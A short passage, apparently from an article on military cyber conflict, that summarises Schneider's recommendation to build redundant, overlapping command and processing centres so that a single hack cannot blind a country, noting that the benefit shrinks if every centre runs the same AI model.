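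Schneider's main recommendation is to build several overlapping command and processing centres, so that no single hack can blind or silence a country. This is expensive and less efficient, but it works without any agreement with the enemy. It would also make attackers less sure that a hack would succeed, which matters because their confidence did the most harm in the wargames. The benefit would be much smaller if every centre ran the same AI model on the same data.
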